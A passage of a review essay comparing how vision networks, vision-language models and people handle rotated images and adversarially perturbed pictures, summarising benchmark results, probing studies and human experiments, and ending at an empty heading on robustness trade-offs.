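The images range from richly detailed to sparse. They include 200 each of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, as well as 52 printed and 52 handwritten English letters. The largest set is 1,623 handwritten characters from Omniglot, which covers 50 scripts, including Greek, Braille and Tolkien's Tengwar.

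For each of three models, the table gives the hit rate, which is the share of true matches to which the model answered yes, and the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of non-matches to which it answered no.

| Images | GPT-5.2: hits | GPT-5.2: correct rejections | Gemini-2.5-Pro: hits | Gemini-2.5-Pro: correct rejections | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: hits | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
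| Photographs | 99.0% | 100% | 85.3% | 100% | 55.3% | 100% |
| Paintings | 99.0% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 27.0% | 100% |
| Cartoons | 96.3% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% | 40.2% | 100% |
| Sketches | 84.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 99.8% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 95.1% | 78.6% | 100% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Handwritten English letters | 39.1% | 96.6% | 37.0% | 99.6% | 26.9% | 98.1% |
| Omniglot characters | 70.2% | 80.9% | 55.1% | 98.7% | 13.6% | 94.7% |

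GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated photographs but only 70% of the rotated Omniglot characters. The photographs were turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90. This difference in angles explains little of GPT-5.2's gap, because the model still recognised 97.9% of photographs turned by 10 to 90 degrees. The angles mattered much more for a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which recognised 29.2% of photographs at the larger turns and 64.3% at the smaller ones.

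People find the task easy. Nine participants judged 60 pairs of characters from five sets, including Armenian and Malayalam, and made no mistakes. They took an average of 2.3 seconds for printed English letters and 2.9 seconds for Malayalam.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar content and have little grasp of shape itself. The scores only partly support this. Gemini-2.5-Pro did better on printed English letters than on Omniglot, as this would predict, but worse on handwritten English letters. GPT-5.2 recognised fewer rotated English letters than rotated Omniglot characters, although English is surely the more familiar script. But it also accepted more false matches on Omniglot, and its overall accuracy was about the same for Omniglot (75.6%) and printed English (74.3%).

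The non-matching pairs may also help explain why photographs were easy. Two different photographs usually differ in colours, objects and background, so a model can reject the pair without considering rotation, whereas two black characters on white differ only in their strokes.

### When a model mostly answers "no"

Accuracy alone can hide a model's bias towards one answer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered no to every pair of handwritten English letters, so it got all the non-matches right and all the matches wrong, for an accuracy of 50%, which is chance. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 64.6% on photographs, where it rejected every non-match but accepted only 29.2% of the matches. InternVL3.5-8B, another open model, tended to answer yes. On printed letters it accepted every match and 84% of the non-matches, for an accuracy of 58%.

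A low hit rate can mean that a model has no information about the match, or that it has the information and still answers no. There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-VL-7B does the latter. When Qiu and colleagues showed it pairs of identical photographs, it accepted only 7% of them as matches. A vision encoder that processes each picture separately turns identical pictures into identical numbers, so the error must arise after the encoding.

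The effect of changing the question varied greatly between models. Qiu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice between two statements: the images show the same character with one image rotated, or they show different characters.

| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Yes-or-no question: hits | Yes-or-no question: correct rejections | Two statements: hits | Two statements: correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
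| Printed English letters | 6.0% | 99.2% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Handwritten English letters | 32.1% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 53.9% |
| Omniglot characters | 13.5% | 94.9% | 88.8% | 39.1% |

On Omniglot, the new wording mostly replaced one kind of error with another. But on printed letters it raised accuracy from about 53% to 90% without any false matches, so the results from the original question had greatly understated the model's ability. The model may have identified both letters and compared their names, which works for an alphabet it knows. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy changed by less than four points on every set, so wording does not explain its misses.

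Examples also helped some models. With two labelled pairs of characters from other scripts as examples, GPT-5.2's hit rate on Malayalam rose from 34.0% to 85.1%, while its correct rejections fell only from 93.6% to 91.5%. This is a real improvement, though it is based on only a few dozen Malayalam characters. Gemini-2.5-Pro's hit rate on the same script fell slightly. Qiu and colleagues also showed sample characters in four orientations at once. This raised Qwen3-VL-30B's hit rate from 2.1% to 87.2% but cut its correct rejections from 100% to 23.4%, so its accuracy rose by only about four points.

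### Which way up is the photograph?

Measuring rotation can mean comparing two pictures or judging a single picture against how the world normally looks. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested models on single photographs, which they rotated counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and asked the models to choose among those four angles.

RotBench has a set of 300 images and a set of 50, which share 25 images. The photographs show people, everyday scenes and landscapes, all cropped to squares so that the shape of the frame does not reveal the rotation. One annotator removed pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are, such as a tabletop seen from directly above. Three people then checked the doubtful cases. The small set, which is the one with human scores, consists entirely of doubtful cases that passed.

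| Small set | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The models could usually identify an upright picture, and the stronger ones an upside-down picture, but none could reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. On the large set, GPT-4o scored 93% at 180 degrees and 19% at 270. When Niu and colleagues asked it only whether a picture had been rotated clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" for most pictures of each kind. GPT-5 did better on this simpler question, with 78 of 100 answers right, so confusing the two directions does not fully explain its low scores at 90 and 270 degrees.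 Niu and colleagues report that it also often confused sideways pictures with upright or upside-down ones.

In one case, GPT-4o clearly read the image correctly but reasoned wrongly about its rotation. The photograph had been turned a quarter turn clockwise, which puts the sky on the right. GPT-4o's written reasoning correctly placed the sky on the right, but then claimed that a counter-clockwise turn would put it there. Confusion about the words probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty, though. Niu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B between 8 and 40 pictures labelled with their angles, which should have made the meaning clear, and saw no consistent improvement.

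Niu and colleagues gave the models captions, object positions, lists of spatial relations and depth maps, but most of these hints helped little, and a gain at one sideways angle often came with a loss at the other. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its accuracy at 90 degrees from 63% to 88% but lowered it at 270 degrees from 19% to 3%, so it had mainly become more inclined to answer "90". Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but its accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees kept swinging back and forth during training.

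Showing Gemini-2.5-Pro the picture along with three copies rotated further helped more. When told to find the most familiar-looking copy and count back from it, the model scored 71% on pictures rotated 90 degrees and 74% on those rotated 270 degrees.

A voting method worked even better for GPT-4o. It rotates the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model for the angle of each version separately, subtracts the added rotation from each answer, and takes the majority result. For example, if the true angle is 270 degrees, the four versions are at 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees. If the model wrongly answers 90 for the first and gets the others right, the subtraction gives 90, 270, 270 and 270, so the majority is right. GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at all four angles with this method, which takes four times as many queries and requires a known list of possible angles.

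Estimating an image's rotation is harder still when the image can be turned by any angle. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 61 degrees on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 89, while random guesses would be off by 90.

### How far did the object turn?

RotBench rotates flat pictures, whereas *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses objects rotated in space. Its benchmark, OR-Bench, has 2,109 questions in eight tasks, based on photographs of 73 products taken every five degrees on a turntable. It leaves out objects that look the same from several sides, such as plain vases. Five people answered a sample of the questions.

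| Task | Guessing | Average of nine open models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50% | 84.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn below, equal to or above 90°? | 33.3% | 37.1% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1% | 19.6% | 27.2% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
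| Which of two turns is larger, or are they equal? | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 56.4% | 72.1% |

The high scores in the top row overstate what the models can do. When the object had not turned, the two pictures were the same frame, so a model could answer correctly by checking whether anything had changed. In the other rows, the models had to judge the size of the change, and the open models did only slightly better than guessing.

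The models' wrong answers also differed from people's. People tended to confuse neighbouring angles, such as 30 and 45 degrees. Wang and colleagues examined three open models closely and found that they chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 92% to nearly 100% of cases, although these were correct only a third of the time. The models did the same without the pictures. With the pictures, they could recognise when an object had not turned at all, but when it had turned, their answers carried little information about how far. They seem to have defaulted to angles that are common in text, which is a form of curve fitting. GPT-5.4 showed a weaker tendency, choosing one of the three angles 69% of the time.

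Wang and colleagues limited every answer to about two dozen words, so the models had little room to reason in writing. This limit could matter for GPT-5.4, but it seems to matter little for the open models, because when Wang and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning with three of them, the average score hardly changed for two and fell for the third.

### Predicting the view after a turn

In OR-Bench's test of prediction, models and people are shown an object and given a turn in words, such as 150 degrees clockwise as seen from above. They then choose which of four photographs shows the result. All four show the same object, so recognising it does not help. The nine open models averaged 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.4 scored 37.5% and people scored 87.2%.

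In a related task, the model has to identify a named view of an object. For example, given the front of a sofa, it has to pick the sofa's left side from three photographs. GPT-5.4 scored 75.9% on this task, twice its score for prediction. A model can often choose correctly by recognising what the side of a sofa looks like, without working out any rotation. This may explain much of the difference.

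GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the newest model in these studies, though it already has successors that may do better. Progress on prediction had been very slow until then. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 36.5%, only one point below GPT-5.4. The improvement was larger on judging turns as small, medium or large, where GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o.

### Where is the information lost?

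A model may fail to measure a rotation because its vision encoder discards the necessary information or its language component doesn't use it. Researchers can distinguish these causes by training a small classifier, called a probe, to measure the rotation from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain the information.

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, applied probes to vision encoders without a language part. The pictures showed strings of letters, fruit on a table, or figures made of cubes. Each pair showed either the same thing from two angles or a thing and its rotated mirror image. Mirror images have the same parts and colours, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising the object.

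Most of the encoders held enough information for the easier versions, in which the camera stayed at the same height. When the cube figures could turn freely in space, only the largest version of DINOv3 had any success. The information was usually strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the last ones. Encoders trained only to predict class labels did worst among the four main families, perhaps because that training rewards a network for ignoring an object's pose. The paper's title is slightly overstated, since the encoders only supplied the information and the probes had to learn the task from thousands of labelled pairs.

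Qiu and colleagues also found that a complete vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fails to use information present in its encoder's output. A probe applied to that output identified which of nine angles an Omniglot character had been rotated by with 83.3% accuracy, but the whole model accepted only 2% of the true matches.

Wang and colleagues also used probes to read the internal state from which a model computes the first word of its answer. On small, medium and large turns, the probes were about 12 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. At least some of the information is therefore lost when the model turns that state into words. But the probes were right only about half the time, far below people's 88.9%, so much of the information was missing from the state or hard to extract.

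Wang and colleagues' remedy, RotationCue, gives the model the unused information as text. A small added network reads an early layer of the vision encoder and estimates whether the object is the same, whether it turned, and whether the turn was small, medium or large. The program then adds these estimates to the question. Qwen3-VL-8B's average over the eight tasks rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, above GPT-5.4's 54.4%, and its score on prediction rose from 32.8% to 49.0%. Two other open models gained 12.6 and 7.9 points. When the researchers supplied the true values instead of estimates, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 65.3%, still well below people's 81.8%. The true values are only rough ranges, which limits how much they can help, but the model evidently also has trouble using correct information.

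Training the language part can help too. Qiu and colleagues left the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B unchanged and fine-tuned the model on sketches with captions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog". None of the training examples mentioned rotation, yet the hit rate on rotated sketches rose from 12.7% to 81.5%, with no false matches. Qiu and colleagues infer that naming the content gives the language part access to the shapes. A simpler possibility is that the model could already tell matches from non-matches and became more likely to answer yes.

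### Recognition or spatial reasoning?

Naming tests recognition, because an object's name stays the same when the object turns. Measuring a rotation or predicting its result requires a representation that changes as the object turns. A model whose internal representation was perfectly invariant to rotation would name a mug correctly at any angle but could not tell how far the mug had turned. A low score on RotBench or on OR-Bench's angle questions is therefore evidence of poor spatial reasoning, but the model may still be excellent at recognising objects.

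The ability a matching task tests depends on the wrong answers it includes. Recognition is enough to tell a rotated dog from a rotated house, but telling a figure from its mirror image requires information about how its parts are arranged in space. SERGE's photographs are close to the first case, and its unfamiliar characters fall between the two.

For the curve-fitting argument, this means that most of the striking failures in these studies show that a vision-language model can name an object correctly without detecting much about its position, which people seem to perceive along with its identity. They do not show that the models fail to recognise what a picture contains when it is rotated.

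## Do people pass the same tests?

The curve-fitting argument assumes that people, who understand images, give the same answer when a picture changes but its content stays the same. With enough time, people recognise almost every rotated object, and perturbations computed against ordinary networks barely affect their answers. They make more mistakes on both tests when they see the picture only briefly. Perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks can change most people's answers, but they are fairly large and may change the picture's content.

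### Perturbed pictures at a glance

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial images made for networks also mislead people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because an image that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead a new viewer. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does.

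The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random noise that interrupted visual processing. They then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbation budget was 32 of 255 brightness steps, eight times the usual budget for ImageNet. Changes of this size are visible, but people with unlimited time generally still see the original animal or vegetable.

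Visible noise could cause mistakes just by hiding part of the picture. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, and reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

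The networks did far worse. Accuracy fell to zero for the ten networks used to compute the perturbations. Two other networks scored between 6% and 17% on the aligned version but at least 85% on the flipped one.

In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". With a slightly larger budget of 40 steps, they chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three groups. The perturbations therefore pushed people towards a particular class, which loss of detail alone would not do.

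The effect did not disappear completely when people had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task this way with 50 people, and the error rate was 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They accept that the aligned version may have hidden more of the important parts of the picture, which would explain some of the difference.

### Small biases without a time limit

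To test fainter perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same picture side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, the picture might be an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants judged which copy looked more like a cat, and others judged which looked more like a truck. Both copies plainly showed an omelette, so the pictured object gave no reason to choose one over the other.

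Three experiments of this kind, with about 390 online participants each, used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. On average, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. Larger perturbations had a stronger effect, but even two-step changes had a measurable one. In the experiment with two target classes, people followed the two-step perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations followed them on 85.3%.

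This is good evidence that people are slightly sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks, but not that they fail the adversarial test, since participants could show this sensitivity without mistaking an omelette for a cat. People made few errors, even at 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single perturbed pictures.

In a further experiment, people usually judged that perturbations from vision transformers looked more like the target class than those from convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with this difference. Perhaps people respond mainly to the part of a perturbation that alters visible shapes.

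### Guessing the network's answer

People can also often guess a network's wrong answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 online participants and asked most of them to "think like a machine" and pick the network's label for an image. Many of the images were meaningless patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. Others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with a misleading texture.

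Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed their data and calculated the average share of images on which a person and the network agreed.

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: the network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
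| Patterns: the network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered texture: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most for the task with 48 labels. Someone who guesses on all 48 patterns will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing by this rule. The real participants averaged about five matches, which is clearly better than guessing, but none of the 335 people in the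 two versions of this task matched the network on even half of the patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes, and ran five experiments to check:

1. They changed the wrong options. One pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, was a "volcano" to the network, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement was 28.5% with such tempting options and 49.8% with random ones, when guessing would give 25%.
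2. They chose different patterns that a network had assigned to the same ten classes. Agreement was well above chance for one set and below chance for the other.
3. They compared patterns made for ImageNet networks with patterns made for digit networks. With ten options, agreement was about 26% for the first kind and close to chance for the second.
4. They made new noise-like images to mislead two ImageNet networks. People matched the networks no more often than chance, on average or on any single image.
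5. They used images on which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. With tempting alternatives, people agreed with the networks less often than chance.

Those results make educated guessing a convincing explanation for the agreement. They also show how much measured agreement depends on the tester's choice of images and wrong answers.

A person can guess a network's label for an image without being misled by the image. Zhou and Firestone point out that people can see a cloud's resemblance to a dog without thinking it is one. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous perturbed panda. Their results suggest that people can see some of the cues networks use, but don't show that those cues change what people think a picture contains.

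### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more than those made with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with those from three adversarially trained versions. The 119 online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, bird and crab.

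Most of their analysis concerns an ℓ2 budget of up to 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values would move each value by about 20 of its 255 steps, while the usual ImageNet budget allows 4 steps. People cope well with random noise of size 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures (about 130).

Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations came from a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed the perturbation at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing alone does not explain the mistakes.

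Gaziv and colleagues also tested a second robust network, with the same design and training but different random starting weights. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network. This gap is much smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "wormholes" from one perceived category to another, and treat them as disruptions of human vision. But the perturbations may simply add enough of a dog to the image for "dog" to be a reasonable answer. People chose the target about 70% of the time even when perturbations of the same size were applied to pure noise, which shows no animal, so the perturbations themselves must have supplied something recognisable.

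In that case, the results weaken the premise that perturbations leave the content the same, rather than the premise that people keep their answers. Bartoldson and colleagues' human check supports the same conclusion at a smaller perturbation budget, since people could no longer see the original object in some of the attacked pictures. Elsayed and colleagues had better grounds for saying they had fooled their viewers, because people with more time could still see what the picture originally showed.

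### People and turned objects

People are not fully rotation-invariant either. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of figures made from cubes and asked whether the two had the same shape. The time people took to recognise a match rose linearly with the angle between the figures, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the picture. This suggests that people mentally rotate one figure until it lines up with the other.

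Naming an object is easier than comparing two unfamiliar figures, but in 1985 Pierre Jolicoeur found that people still took longer to name sketches of everyday objects the further the sketches were turned from upright. Ollikka and colleagues describe the delay as proportional to the angle of rotation.

Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise whose it is, and the loss is greater than for most other objects. Psychologists call this the face-inversion effect. One common explanation is that people have had far more practice with upright faces, which would resemble a network's difficulty with poses that were rare in its training pictures. But people can still tell at once that an upside-down face is a face, so the loss mainly affects identifying the person, which is a finer judgement than most rotation tests require.

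Most of this evidence concerns delays, whereas most tests of networks count errors. An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture, so it cannot take longer over a difficult one. To compare people and networks fairly, testers need to measure people's accuracy at different viewing times.

### Fifty-one objects in unusual poses

Ollikka and colleagues did this with 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet classes, including a guitar, a canoe and a frying pan. They rendered each object without a background in 180 random rotations and gave the pictures to Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the best network in Abbas and Deny's earlier comparison. They selected 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, and 45 rotated ones that it had got wrong. There were only 45 of these because EfficientNet had labelled the other six objects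 correctly in all 180 rotations.

Every picture came with two possible labels. When EfficientNet had mislabelled the picture, the wrong option was the label it had given. Otherwise, the wrong option was usually the network's second choice.

The 24 observers were students in Finland. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of coloured noise. Each person saw each object in only one pose, because recognising an object once makes it easier to recognise from other angles. Afterwards, they saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer. Ollikka and colleagues think the earlier glimpse had little effect on these answers, because the untimed task was so easy.

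They gave the same choices to five vision-only networks and seven vision-language models. They left out EfficientNet because they had used it to choose the pictures.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five pure vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
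| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so a viewer who scores 70% by recognising some objects and guessing the rest has recognised only about 40% of them. SWAG scored close to 70%, as did people given 40 milliseconds to look. With unlimited time, people did as well on turned objects as on upright ones. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that the few remaining mistakes came from pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a label.

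The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage, because EfficientNet had already mislabelled nearly half of the turned ones. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the turned pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People did about equally well on both sets. In Abbas and Deny's earlier work, EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two sets by that rate raises the networks' average on turned objects from about 67% to 76%. Even after this rough correction, a large gap remains between networks and people. On the set that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, SWAG scored 82%, while people with unlimited time scored nearly 100%. The wrong labels may still have favoured people slightly on that set, since a network had picked them as plausible alternatives.

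Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people, and its two versions lost only 4.7 and 2.7 points on the pictures that had misled EfficientNet. The reason is unclear. Like people, vision-language models receive the two labels along with the picture, so they may be able to check which label fits better. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that Gemini may have trained on more rotated objects, or even on these 3D models, which were available online.

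The language models' scores also depend on details of the test. Any answer other than the two labels counted as wrong, which may be one reason Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%. On the pictures that had misled EfficientNet, a change of wording lowered one Gemini score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the newest models compare with people.

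### Why people need time

The noise after each picture probably disrupted feedback in the brain as well as ending the view. In the first 80 milliseconds or so, visual information mainly passes forward through the brain's visual areas. After that, later areas increasingly send signals back to earlier ones, and previous studies suggest that a noise mask disrupts these signals. Ollikka and colleagues think this disruption could explain why people did so much better when they saw a picture for 150 milliseconds than for 40. The brain may also need longer to gather enough evidence from an awkward view.

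Eye movements and exchanges with other parts of the brain could also help, but they take at least 150 milliseconds to begin, so they cannot explain the earlier improvement. They may contribute to the rise from 88.4% to 98.9%. The experiment did not separate these possibilities, so it does not show that adding feedback connections to a network would make it recognise turned objects as people do.

### The same score, different mistakes

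Two viewers with the same accuracy may make their mistakes on different pictures. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the share of pictures on which both viewers are right or both are wrong. The expected value is the share that would result if their mistakes were unrelated. If the viewers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, it is

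expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose a person and a network each label 70 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 49 pictures and both wrong on about 9, so the expected agreement is 0.58. If they are actually both right on 55 and both wrong on 15, the observed agreement is 0.70, and κ is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. κ would be 1 if they had failed on the same pictures and 0 if they had agreed only as often as expected by chance.

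Ollikka and colleagues compared the five vision networks with people who saw the turned objects for 40 milliseconds. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's, even though the average scores were similar. The choice of pictures may have exaggerated this difference a little, because half of them were hard for networks in general but no harder than the rest for people.

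Some of the mistakes suggest how people and networks might differ. All five networks labelled a turned stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised the stretcher from its overall structure. The networks also recognised a jellyfish when most people chose the other option, "lampshade". In 40 milliseconds, people may have seen only a shape and colour that fit both, whereas the networks could use the pattern on the jellyfish's surface. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely more on structure and networks more on detail, but they judged these examples by eye. A proper test would change an object's texture and structure separately.

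### Performance and competence

Chaz Firestone, who co-authored the guessing experiments, distinguishes competence, which is what a person or machine knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do in a particular test. A person who cannot read a sign in the dark may still be an excellent reader. Similarly, Ollikka and colleagues' observers failed on many turned objects at 40 milliseconds, but their untimed answers showed that they could recognise those objects.

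Zhou and Firestone note that networks usually receive the image file directly, whereas people have to look at a screen. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel that a monitor displays. People may therefore give the same answer to the altered image because of the limits of screens and eyes, rather than because they understand the content better than networks do.

Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight explains most of the difference. People could match some patterns to the network's label but not others, though the same method produced both kinds and neither had obviously finer detail. Networks also fail after easily visible changes, such as a new colour or pose. Both points seem right, but eyesight could still explain the difference for the faintest perturbations.

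Networks can also perform below their competence. Qiu and colleagues found that a vision-language model could match rotated letters when they reworded the question. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels even for a meaningless pattern, and it has no label for a pattern that merely resembles a bagel.

But anyone could use this distinction to excuse any failure, so a claim about hidden competence needs a test that removes the supposed obstacle. Researchers did this for people by giving them more time. For a network, they could change the question, offer an option such as "none of these", or use a probe to examine the model's internal activations.

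A fair comparison should give people and networks the same pictures and the same answer choices, and should not select pictures because either side got them wrong. Elsayed and colleagues added a blurring layer, which is one way to make the visual information that people and networks receive more similar. Testers also need to report effect sizes, since a slight bias can be statistically significant in a large group.

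The attack is the hardest part of the test to equalise, because testers can calculate the most harmful changes from a network's weights but not from a person's brain. Gaziv and colleagues therefore consider it fairest to compare people with a second network that the attacker did not use. This makes the comparison more equal, but people have still never faced an attack designed from full knowledge of their visual system. The human experiments show that people withstand most perturbations made for ordinary networks. They don't show how people would do against the strongest possible attack within the same budget.

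## Do the two tests measure the same ability?

Training a network for one kind of robustness has usually left the other unchanged or made it worse, which suggests that the two tests don't measure a single ability to generalise. If they did, a network that improved on either test should also classify images more as people do, and the evidence for this is mixed. Adversarially trained networks resemble human vision more than ordinary networks do in some respects, but they disagree with people about many images on which people largely agree with one another.

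### Training for both at once

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, found that networks became less robust to adversarial attack as they became more robust to rotation, and vice versa. They trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks on randomly rotated images, widening the range of rotation in steps up to 180 degrees either way, and attacked each network with PGD. They also trained networks adversarially with increasing perturbation budgets and measured how often a random rotation changed the predicted label. The trade-off appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

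The table gives their results for VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Randomly turned pictures | PGD attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| On turned pictures | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, on turned pictures | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial first, then on turned pictures | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
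| On turned pictures first, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| On turned pictures first, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adversarial training alone hardly affected accuracy on rotated pictures (34.0% against 33.1%), consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' earlier finding. For this network, "no transfer" describes the result better than "trade-off". Kamath and colleagues report a decline after adversarial training, but they measure the share of pictures whose predicted label stays the same after rotation, even if that label is wrong.

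The trade-off is much clearer when one network has to learn both. Training for one and then the other failed because the network lost the first kind of robustness while it learned the second. Training for both together produced a network that was mediocre at everything. Kamath and colleagues did better by starting with small perturbations and a narrower range of rotations, then increasing both during training. Their network, in the last row, beats simple joint training in all three columns, so part of the trade-off came from the training method. It is still about 8 points less robust to PGD than the adversarial specialist and 21 points less accurate on rotated pictures than the rotation specialist.

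*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar result. Its best joint method, which trains against all the threats, performed worse than specialised networks in every setting except one that combined a pixel attack with a rotation and shift.

VGG16 is a small network by current standards. Larger networks and synthetic images have since raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They might also reduce the conflict between adversarial robustness and rotation invariance, but these experiments cannot show whether they would.

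### Where the conflict comes from

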